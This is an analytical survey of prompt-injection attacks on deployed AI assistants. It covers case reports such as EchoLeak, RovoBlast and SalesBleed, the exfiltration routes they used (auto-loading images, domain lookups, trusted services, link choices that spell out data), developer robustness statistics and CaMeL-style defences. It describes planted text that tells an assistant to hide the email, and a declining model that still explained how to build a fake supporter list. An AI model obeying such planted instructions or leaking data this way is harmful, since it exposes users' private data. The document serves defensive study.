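Competitions use staged deployments, but security researchers also attack products already in use, normally in accounts they control, and publish the results as case reports. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams, is a typical case. The start-up Aim Security spent about three months working out how Copilot operated, found a way to steal data from it in January 2025 and told Microsoft privately. Microsoft tried a fix in April, discovered further problems in May and took about five months in all to repair the flaw (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Aim published its findings on June 11, after the repair. Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited.

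A case report of data exfiltration proves that an outsider's text could once make the product send data to an outsider's server. It can't show how often this happened. Suppose a researcher finds that a hotel's email can make a travel agency's assistant send out a booking number, and the agency fixes the flaw. Any email that arrived before the fix could have exploited it, but the report gives no evidence that one did.

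Success rates in case reports also mean something different from those in competitions, because competitions count failed drafts and case reports usually describe only the finished attack. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026), by PromptArmor, a company that sells protection against such flaws, reports five successes in five trials. That result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 55%, and it leaves out whatever work went into finding the attack.

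### Five repaired cases

We can see what the cases have in common by comparing where the attacker's material entered, what data the assistant could reach, and how the data got out.

| Case | Entry | Data within reach | Exit | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email to an employee | The employee's mail and files | An image that loaded automatically | May 2025 |
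| RovoBlast, Atlassian Rovo | A link that filled in the user's message | Company tickets, documents and connected services | The address of an image | July 8, 2026 |
| Claude's web tool | A web page | Memories of the user's past conversations | The choice of which links to follow | By July 15, 2026 |
| SalesBleed, Salesforce Agentforce | A public form for sales enquiries | Customer records | A domain lookup | August 18, 2026 |
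| Microsoft Copilot Cowork | A downloaded add-on containing a script | Mail, files and chat history | A service that copies files | By August 19, 2026 |

Microsoft's advisory confirms the first repair, and a record on the bug-reporting platform Bugcrowd confirms the second. The dates for the other three come from the people who found the flaws or from writers who followed the cases.

In EchoLeak, the employee didn't have to open the attacker's email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain that when the employee later asked Copilot a question, the software looked up related mail and put the planted text in the context. Three defences stood in the way:

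- A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the attacker had worded the email as if it were addressed to a person.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's replies, but it didn't cover a less common way of writing them.
- The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request.

Once the reply appeared, the browser requested the image and the data went out with the request. The planted text also included an instruction not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen a broken image at most. Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click anything, but someone still had to ask Copilot a question.

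RovoBlast did require the user to click a link. It targeted Rovo, Atlassian's assistant for Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which holds company documents. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes how a link to Atlassian's own site could carry a complete message, which Rovo acted on as though the user had typed it. The OpenClaw agent had a similar fault in its group chats, where the software gave strangers' messages the user's role. A filter that inspects only documents and tool results would miss text that arrives this way. The RovoBlast demonstration extracted a private access key from Confluence, according to The Hacker News (2026), and the flaw's finder checked that Atlassian's fix worked.

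A flaw in Claude's web tool made it possible to get around a rule meant to keep private data out of web addresses. The rule let the tool open only addresses that the user had typed, that Claude's search tool had returned, or that appeared on a page the tool had already opened. Willison reports that the researcher Ayush Paul exploited the last permission. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following the links.

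Claude wrote none of the addresses, so it never broke the rule, but its choice of links leaked the data. If a page offers k links, one choice can convey up to log₂ k bits. With one link for each of the 26 letters, that is about 4.7 bits, and spelling a ten-letter surname takes ten choices. Checking who wrote an address therefore can't prevent a leak if the attacker supplies enough addresses to choose from.

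The SalesBleed attack began with a form on which potential customers leave their details. Salesforce copies the entries directly into the company's customer database, where planted text can remain until an employee's agent processes the record. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that the security company Zenity used this route to obtain company names and deal sizes. Zenity could have used it to request any other data that the agent's query tool could reach.

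The data left through a domain lookup. Before a computer contacts a website, it looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system. If the requested name contains stolen data, whoever runs the name server for that domain can read it, even if no page loads. This method bypassed Salesforce's Trusted URLs control, which removes links to unapproved sites.

Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office work, runs programs in a sandbox that is supposed to block access to untrusted sites. Users can add "skills", files that teach the agent a task and may include scripts. In PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* (2026), a script in a downloaded skill used a file-copying service outside the sandbox to contact the attacker's server. The script could send data out and fetch new commands, and it kept running after the user pressed stop.

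In this case the model only had to run a script that came with a skill the user had chosen. The script carried out the rest of the attack, so training the model to ignore planted instructions would probably not have helped much. Injection benchmarks that measure only whether a model obeys planted text would miss the flaw.

### Exits that recur

Images are the most common way of getting data out in these reports. In September 2025, a year before SalesBleed, researchers at Noma Security used an image to get customer data out of Agentforce through the same enquiry form. Willison explains that Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains but had let one of those domains expire, and the researchers registered it. They named the flaw ForcedLeak.

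Images in messages can also leak data. Copilot Cowork asks for permission before it emails other people, but in May 2026 PromptArmor found that it could message its own user without asking. Such a message could contain an image hosted on the attacker's site. When the user opened the message, the request for the image sent the attacker links that anyone could use to download the user's files. An operator who checked only the recipients of messages would have missed the leak, because the message went only to the user.

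Several leaks passed through a trusted service. A list of approved sites restricts where a request can go first, but an outsider may be able to read what arrives there:

- In the email program Superhuman, images could load from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, so the attacker could collect stolen mail in a form.
- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact Anthropic's own API, and an attacker could have it upload files there with the attacker's access key.
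- Google's programming tool Antigravity approved by default a site on which anyone can record incoming web requests.

Willison describes all three. Suppose the travel agency approves only its own website and a survey company it uses. Anyone can open an account with the survey company, so a thief could have the assistant enter the booking number in the thief's own survey, and the log would show only approved addresses.

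SearchLeak, which Varonis found in Microsoft 365 Copilot's search feature in 2026, used a Bing service in this way, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. The assistant had no direct internet access. Varonis presents its conclusion that data theft doesn't always require such access as an addition to Willison's three conditions, but the third condition already covers this because it includes any way to send data out.

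Data can also leave by routes the customer cannot see. ShadowLeak was an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the outgoing request came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software could have no trace of it. A company could therefore search its own network logs and find nothing even if a theft had happened. The researchers who found the attack reported that it succeeded in all of their repeated controlled tests.

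### Closing an exit or recognising an attack

Anthropic fixed Claude's web tool by removing its ability to follow links on pages it had opened. The fix works regardless of how an attacker words the instructions, but the tool can no longer move from one page to the next in ordinary research.

Microsoft's classifier was meant to recognise attacks, but rewording an attack was enough to evade it. After EchoLeak, according to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began to strip some kinds of links and images from incoming mail, and it reportedly let customers keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain settings. Excluding outside messages blocks one route for attacks, but Copilot may then miss an email that the user needs. Reddy and Gujral also recommend strictly separating trusted from untrusted text, for example by putting tags around outside content. The role-confusion experiments of Ye and colleagues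 cast doubt on whether tags alone could do this.

Salesforce's experience shows the limits of both approaches. After ForcedLeak, it corrected its list of approved domains and introduced Trusted URLs. Noma's Alon Tron told Dataconomy that the patches were effective but that Salesforce was also working on better prompt filtering to fix the root cause. A year later, Zenity submitted its text through the same form, got past whatever filtering Salesforce had added, and extracted the data by a route that Trusted URLs didn't cover.

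Recognising attacks reliably would protect every exit at once, but Willison argues that filters are not reliable enough, because an attacker who can keep trying will find the 1% of attacks that a 99% filter misses. The repaired cases support closing exits instead, but they also show how hard it is to list them all, since few people would think of a domain lookup or a sequence of links as a way to send data out.

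An operator can also reduce the amount of data an attacker could steal. Varonis advises companies to disconnect services that Rovo doesn't need and to keep legal, financial and personnel files out of its reach. This limits the loss however the attacker gets in and gets data out, though it doesn't prevent the attack. If the travel assistant can open only the current customer's booking, a successful attack exposes one booking instead of thousands.

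### Publication without a repair

Researchers sometimes publish a flaw before it is fixed. PromptArmor found a second route into Rovo, through an uploaded document, and reported it to Atlassian on May 23, 2026. PromptArmor received a case number two days later and followed up twice, but heard nothing more. On August 5 it published *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, while the flaw was still unfixed.

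The attack used Rovo's tool for opening web addresses. It worked even when a company had switched off web search, because that setting disabled searching but not the tool for opening results. An administrator going by the setting's name would have thought data could not leave this way. The Hacker News had found no confirmation of a fix by August 8, and noted that only PromptArmor had reported the finding about the setting. Atlassian's July fix had closed the link route, but it was unclear whether it also affected the document route.

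Publishing a flaw before it is fixed lets customers protect themselves, for instance by restricting who can use the assistant, but it also informs attackers. Waiting is risky too. *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data* (Kantra, 2026) describes CoSnitch, a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot that Varonis reported in December 2025. The final fix came about eight months later, on August 18, 2026. Until then, users could not take precautions against a flaw they had not heard of, and anyone else who discovered it could have used it.

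Other weaknesses remain because the vendor or the finder regards them as part of the design. PromptArmor described the Copilot Cowork leak through messages as a risk of giving one agent access to many systems, rather than as a bug to repair. Google listed data theft through planted instructions in Antigravity as a known issue, which made it ineligible for a reward, although the company said it was working on a fix. Willison recounts that the makers of Cursor, another programming tool, answered a report with "This is a known issue" and advised users to connect only to sources with trusted content.

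### Attackers outside the laboratory

The case reports come from researchers, who did not intend to use the data. Evidence about real attackers is thinner, and much of it shows only attempts. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text designed to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. This is evidence that someone tried the attack, but a scan of the web can't establish that an agent read the text, obeyed it and had funds to send.

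Suppose agents visit pages with this hidden text 1,000 times, and 100 of those visits are by agents that can make payments. If agents obey the text on 2% of visits, they would make about two payments. If they obey on 0.1%, they would probably make none. The scan would have found the same pages in both cases, so it doesn't measure how many payments agents make.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools for indirect prompt injection against agents. Such tools could make attacks cheaper and more common. Their existence is evidence of demand, or at least of expected demand, but it does not show that anyone has been harmed.

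*Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (The Hacker News, September 2026) described a hacking group that put a prompt into a malicious script to interfere with AI-assisted analysis of the code, rather than to steal data. Presumably the group hoped that a model would refuse to process text about nuclear weapons and leave the script unexamined. If so, the attack used the model's safety training to hinder the people the model was supposed to help. Benchmarks that count only forbidden actions would score such a refusal as safe behaviour.

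Planted instructions can come from companies as well as criminals. Alibaba Cloud used prompts to ask AI agents for local data and their operating instructions, as part of its measures against abuse. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the company said in December 2026 that it would stop. Its statement is better evidence that the prompts were deliberate than a scan could provide, since a scanner can only infer the writer's intent. Evidence of intent doesn't show how many agents disclosed anything.

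Confirmed harm is easier to find where attackers use agents as tools. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes an attacker who used a group of agents to compromise thousands of real login credentials for financial gain. Because the attacker was operating the agents, the case is not evidence that strangers can hijack other people's assistants.

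Developers can observe this kind of misuse in their own records. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. The attackers told the model that it was doing defensive work for a security company, and they divided the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, a method that closely resembles session splitting.

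The report confirms that the technique has worked in a real operation. It can't be used to estimate a success rate, because a developer knows only about the campaigns it has detected. Attackers who split the work into requests too small to stand out, or spread it over unconnected accounts, are less likely to be detected, so misuse reports may describe less careful attackers better than more careful ones.

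### Who reports, and what remains unknown

Aim, Noma, PromptArmor, Varonis and Zenity all sell security products or services. This gives them a commercial reason to look for flaws, which is useful to everyone, but also to make them sound alarming. Varonis, for example, warns that companies can't fully uninstall Rovo. The Hacker News adds that administrators can block it for supported applications, but on a site with several Jira products they have to block it for all of them to remove the shared features.

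Severity ratings also differ. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Varonis called SearchLeak critical, while Microsoft rated it 6.5 out of 10, partly because the user had to click a link. For EchoLeak, Microsoft gave the higher score, 9.3, compared with 7.5 in the US National Vulnerability Database. These scores measure how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much damage it could do, not how often anyone has used it.

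The number of reports is also a poor measure of risk. Researchers concentrate on widely used products, so the many findings about Copilot may reflect how many researchers study it. CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, is also incomplete. Microsoft listed EchoLeak there for transparency, although customers had nothing to install, but neither of the two Rovo flaws had an entry a month after the first fix.

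News coverage sometimes groups different problems together. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) presents four July findings as sharing an underlying pattern. In one of them, Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could forge a user's click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's mail. The extension started one of Claude's built-in tasks, so it didn't have to plant any text. The attack worked because Claude for Chrome didn't check whether the click was real. The developer can add that check without making the model better at recognising hostile instructions.

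Statements that nobody has exploited a flaw need similar care. Microsoft's statement to that effect about EchoLeak carries some weight because the company could examine its own servers first. The two reports on Rovo contain no evidence of real attacks, but The Hacker News stresses that this does not mean none took place. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user who returned to the chat saw ordinary suggestions for organising tickets and no sign of the theft, so victims of such an attack would have had little reason to report it.

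Some flaws never become public. Vendors can fix online services without customers having to install anything, so they can also fix them without telling customers. Anthropic declined to pay Paul a reward for the link-following flaw, saying its own staff had already found it. Without Paul's account, outsiders might never have learned about it.

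## Developers' tests of their own models and defences

An outsider whose attack on a product fails usually can't tell whether the model or a filter stopped it. A developer can run the same attack thousands of times before release, with the filters on and off, and record where each attempt failed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish some of their results in system cards (Google calls them model cards), which describe how they built and tested a model. These companies choose which tests to run and which results to publish.

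### Conversations

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) covers one model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks some requests about biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser limits, and only people and organisations vetted by Anthropic can use it directly. On 300 harmful requests about elections, each sent as a single message without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 gave a harmless reply 99.67% of the time. It responded appropriately in 90% of adversarial conversations about elections, plus or minus five percentage points.

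The failure rate thus rises from about 0.3% to 10%, but the extra turns may not explain all of the rise. The two tests used different cases, and "appropriate" may be a stricter standard than "harmless". Other recent Claude models scored between 91% and 93% without a system prompt, except Fable 5, which scored 88%. The margins of error overlap, so the test can't rank the models. Fable 5.1 scored 88% with the system prompt from Anthropic's website.

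In one of these conversations, a user kept rephrasing a request for a list of campaign supporters with invented identities. The model kept declining, but while declining it described how someone could put such a list together. A judge that looks only for refusals would record a failed attack, although the user had obtained part of what they wanted.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports separate tests for fixed jailbreak prompts and multi-turn jailbreaks. OpenAI describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer exchanges, based on its own tests and work by outside testers. This comparison helps someone choose between the two models, but an operator who wants to know how many tries an attacker would need also has to know what kind of attacker was tested, the query budget and the success rate. Similar detail is needed to interpret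 Anthropic's statement that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, because a more thorough search would make that statement stronger evidence.

### Planted instructions

Anthropic tests prompt injection in coding, tool use, browsers, and agents that operate a computer through its screen. In the tests of Fable 5.1, a classifier could pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. Users get the same setup, so the tests are realistic, but some of the measured resistance may come from the classifier or Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 was its most robust model to date on an external injection benchmark.

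In tests of earlier models, attack success depended heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat, which covered the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These last two percentages match 11/14 and 8/14, so the test may have had as few as 14 scenarios. If so, attacks succeeded in three fewer scenarios with safeguards, a difference that could easily be chance.

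*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, compares that April 2026 model with two predecessors. The table gives attack success rates, and its computer-use figures are for one attempt with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting.

| Model | Computer use, one attempt | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
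| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.68% | 0% |

The browser figure of 0.68% is one success in 148 cases. The other browser percentages also fit a total of 148. If so, safeguards cut the successes against Opus 4.6 from 119 to 11, a drop so large that their effect is hard to doubt. For Mythos Preview, the safeguards removed only one success, so that row gives almost no evidence about whether they work. The improvement in the model itself, however, is far too large to be chance.

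A newer model can also have a higher attack success rate than an older one. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the June card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded at a rate of 0.41% against that model and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Four months earlier, the rate for Opus 4.6 in coding had been 0%. Anthropic's coding agents may have become easier to hijack between February and June, but a stronger attack would also raise the rate.

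OpenAI's figures come from a model trained to attack other models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes its training through self-play, in which a model improves by practising against an opponent. OpenAI built it because human red-teaming did not scale and because its latest models had saturated the common robustness tests, scoring so close to 100% that the tests could no longer distinguish between them.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the results of an August 2026 update. GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Instructions hidden in tool results succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, so they don't measure how likely someone is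 to break into a working product.

In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol's robustness was 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. These figures imply attack success rates of 0.01% and 2.87%. The indirect rate is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which would be an improvement if OpenAI used the same attacker and environments in both tests.

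OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to make its models more robust. A model trained against one attacker may resist that attacker better than it resists others. This happened with the model that Rahman and colleagues trained on ActorBreaker's conversations.

Anthropic's 0.41% and OpenAI's 2.87% are not directly comparable, because the attackers, tasks and safeguards differed. Some of Anthropic's figures measure the success rate of single attempts and others the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts, while OpenAI averages over attempts. Comparisons within one table are more reliable, provided that the attacker and the budget stayed the same.

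The Fable 5.1 card gives less space to privacy. It reports evaluations in seven areas, and memorization of training data is not one of them. According to the card, Anthropic removes duplicates from its training data, which probably reduces memorization because models tend to memorize repeated text.

Outsiders can check how developers report their tests more easily than they can check the results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the cards are but does not test the models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the evaluation approach, so readers may need to consult more than one Google card.

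Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 have since replaced the newest of these models, so none of the percentages describes the current flagships. Fable 5.2's card has its own section on prompt injection, according to the table of contents in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on November 17, 2026.

### What repeated attempts add up to

If attempts are independent, an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 independent attempts.

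Digital Applied's 0.41% figure for Fable 5 could be a share of scenarios or a share of attempts, and the test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If it is a share of scenarios, the model resisted attack in nearly all of them. If it is a share of attempts, and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made all 200 would have a 56% chance of succeeding in a given scenario. The same calculation gives 99% for Opus 4.8, so a fivefold difference between the models per attempt would fall to less than twofold over 200 attempts.

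Real attempts are rarely independent, and assuming that they are can cause errors in either direction. Suppose the travel agency tests planted emails and finds that 1% of first attempts make the assistant book an expensive suite. The table shows three ways the attack could continue.

| How the attempts are related | Chance of success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| In 1% of scenarios the attack always works, and in the others it never does | 1% |
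| Every attempt has a separate 1% chance | 63% |
| The attacker learns, and the chance doubles after every 25 attempts | 98% |

A test of first attempts would give the same 1% success rate in all three cases. To tell them apart, the tester has to let the attacker continue and record when each success occurs.

Claude Opus 4.6 falls between the first two rows. Attacks on its computer-use agent succeeded on the first attempt 17.8% of the time on average, but about a fifth of the scenarios had still not been breached after 200 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have breached more than 99% of scenarios within 25 attempts. Some scenarios must therefore be much harder than average, so the average first-attempt rate is a poor guide to any one scenario.

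Attackers can learn from each failure by dropping approaches that got nowhere and developing ones that nearly worked, so the hundredth attempt is usually better than the first. The contestants in *LLMail-Inject* who wrote hundreds of emails before beating a defence were doing this. Multiplying the failure rates of their early drafts would badly underestimate their chance of eventually succeeding.

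Attacks on many users aren't independent. Anthropic's card gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If planted emails succeed 1% of the time, a thousand recipients would suffer ten successful attacks on average. But the recipients' assistants all run the same model and read the same text, so a single email might fail on everyone or work on hundreds of people, depending on how good it is.

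### What a clean record can rule out

When none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. The usual upper bound is the highest rate p that would leave a 5% chance of seeing no successes:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. The approximation 3/n works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The values in the last column below are calculated with the true rate equal to the upper bound.

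| Attempts without a success | Upper bound on the rate | Chance of a success in 100 further attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 148 | 2.0% | 87% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 720 | 0.42% | 34% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10% |

So a tester who has seen 300 attacks fail can't rule out a success rate high enough that someone with 100 tries would probably get through. The first row corresponds to the browser test of Mythos Preview with safeguards, and the third to the July 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's coding agent that Willison reported. The true rates may be far below these bounds, but the tests included too few attempts to show whether they are.

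The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of ten emails, each sent 30 times, and each email either always works or never does. The tester then has only ten independent results, and the upper bound is 26%. The results of *PIPETTE* suggest that small changes in wording may help less than they seem to.

The bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. If the agency hires a more skilled attacker, the earlier attempts provide no statistical guarantee about that attacker's success rate. In September 2026, OpenAI similarly warned in the alignment section of its GPT-6 Astra card that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

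### Fixed and adaptive tests of a defence

A fixed test of a defence replays stored attacks, which can show that an update has reintroduced an old vulnerability. But people usually developed those attacks against systems without the defence, so they had no reason to work around it.

Suppose the travel agency installs a filter on incoming email, and the success rate of 1,000 stored attacks drops from 30% to 1%. The agency then hires a tester who knows how the filter works and can revise each email after seeing the result. With the same query budget in both tests, the tester succeeds in 80 of 100 scenarios with the filter off and 55 with it on. Both results can be correct, because the filter can stop nearly all the stored attacks that used to work and still fail against an informed attacker in more than half the scenarios.

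*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes adaptive attacks that Google DeepMind runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini, including attempts to extract data. The Hacker News (2025) reports that this automated red-teaming got past the defences under test and made the baseline ones ineffective. Google DeepMind concluded that resisting planted instructions would require defences at every layer, from the model to the hardware it runs on.

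*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) argues more generally that warnings in the prompt and training against injection provide no formal guarantee and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. These defences are still useful, since the browser safeguards stopped most of the attacks that would have worked on Opus 4.6. But an operator should want to know whether the attacker in a published test was allowed to adapt to the safeguards.

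Adaptive tests can prove that a defence is vulnerable but not that it is secure, because an attacker who fails may only have lacked time or ideas. In May 2025, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* called Gemini 2.5 the company's most secure model family so far. Gemini 2.5 Pro later did much worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe.

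### CaMeL and guarantees by design

Programmers largely solved SQL injection by sending commands and outside data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data. Language models lack this separation. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds it in the software around the model.

CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models with different jobs. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes a privileged model that reads only the user's request, which the system trusts, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A separate program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and calls the tools. When a step requires reading an email or a web page, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value, such as a time or an address.

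If a customer asks the travel assistant whether a hotel has confirmed a late arrival, the plan might have three steps:

1. Find the hotel's latest email about this booking.
2. Ask the quarantined model whether the email confirms a late arrival, and until what time.
3. Give the customer the answer.

A request for the most expensive suite planted in the email has no effect on the booking, because the plan was complete before any model read the email and contains no step that changes a booking.

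Separating the two models isn't enough when the plan has to use information from an untrusted text. Suppose the agency gives the assistant an email tool, and the customer asks it to send the booking number to the contact address in the hotel's message. If a stranger wrote the message, they could put their own address in it, and the assistant would use the right tool but send the booking number to the stranger.

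CaMeL labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short program that uses the tool, its inputs and their labels to allow or deny the call. For example, if only the customer and the hotel's registered address may receive a booking number, the policy blocks any message that would send it to someone else. The wording of planted text doesn't affect the decision, because the policy never treats it as an instruction.

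*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injection attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest. It also reports that CaMeL was much more secure than three common defences: giving the model only the tools a task needs, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request.

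The defence makes the assistant less useful partly because some tasks can't be planned in advance. For example, a customer might ask the assistant to do whatever the hotel's email requires. The privileged model can't write the steps without knowing what the email contains, and letting the email determine them would remove the protection. Strict policies can also block legitimate actions. If the hotel starts writing from a new address, the interpreter will refuse to send the booking number there until someone approves it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that this loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at writing plans.

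This kind of guarantee, like the bound from differential privacy, covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but only if its assumptions hold. A planted line can still make the quarantined model return a wrong time, and the customer would receive a false answer even though the plan broke no rule. Such attacks may be one reason the AgentDojo result is "nearly all" and not "all".

The guarantee also depends on correct labels. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it gives no protection against a jailbreak by the user. In RovoBlast, a link filled in the user's message. CaMeL would have treated that message as trusted too, unless the surrounding software had labelled it as coming from outside. A user who pastes a stranger's email into the chat creates the same problem.

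People also have to write the policies, and one that allows every address at an approved survey company would repeat a mistake from the case reports. Data can also escape through a choice between permitted actions, as happened when the links Claude's web tool followed spelled out a name. To prevent this, the interpreter would have to track which private values influenced each choice, as well as which values it sent.

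A policy that can only allow or deny calls can't ensure that a necessary call happens. The travel assistant could obey such a policy by sending nothing, which would leave the customer without a room. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. This lets a program check a plan before it runs, including whether required events will happen, such as a confirmation eventually following every booking.
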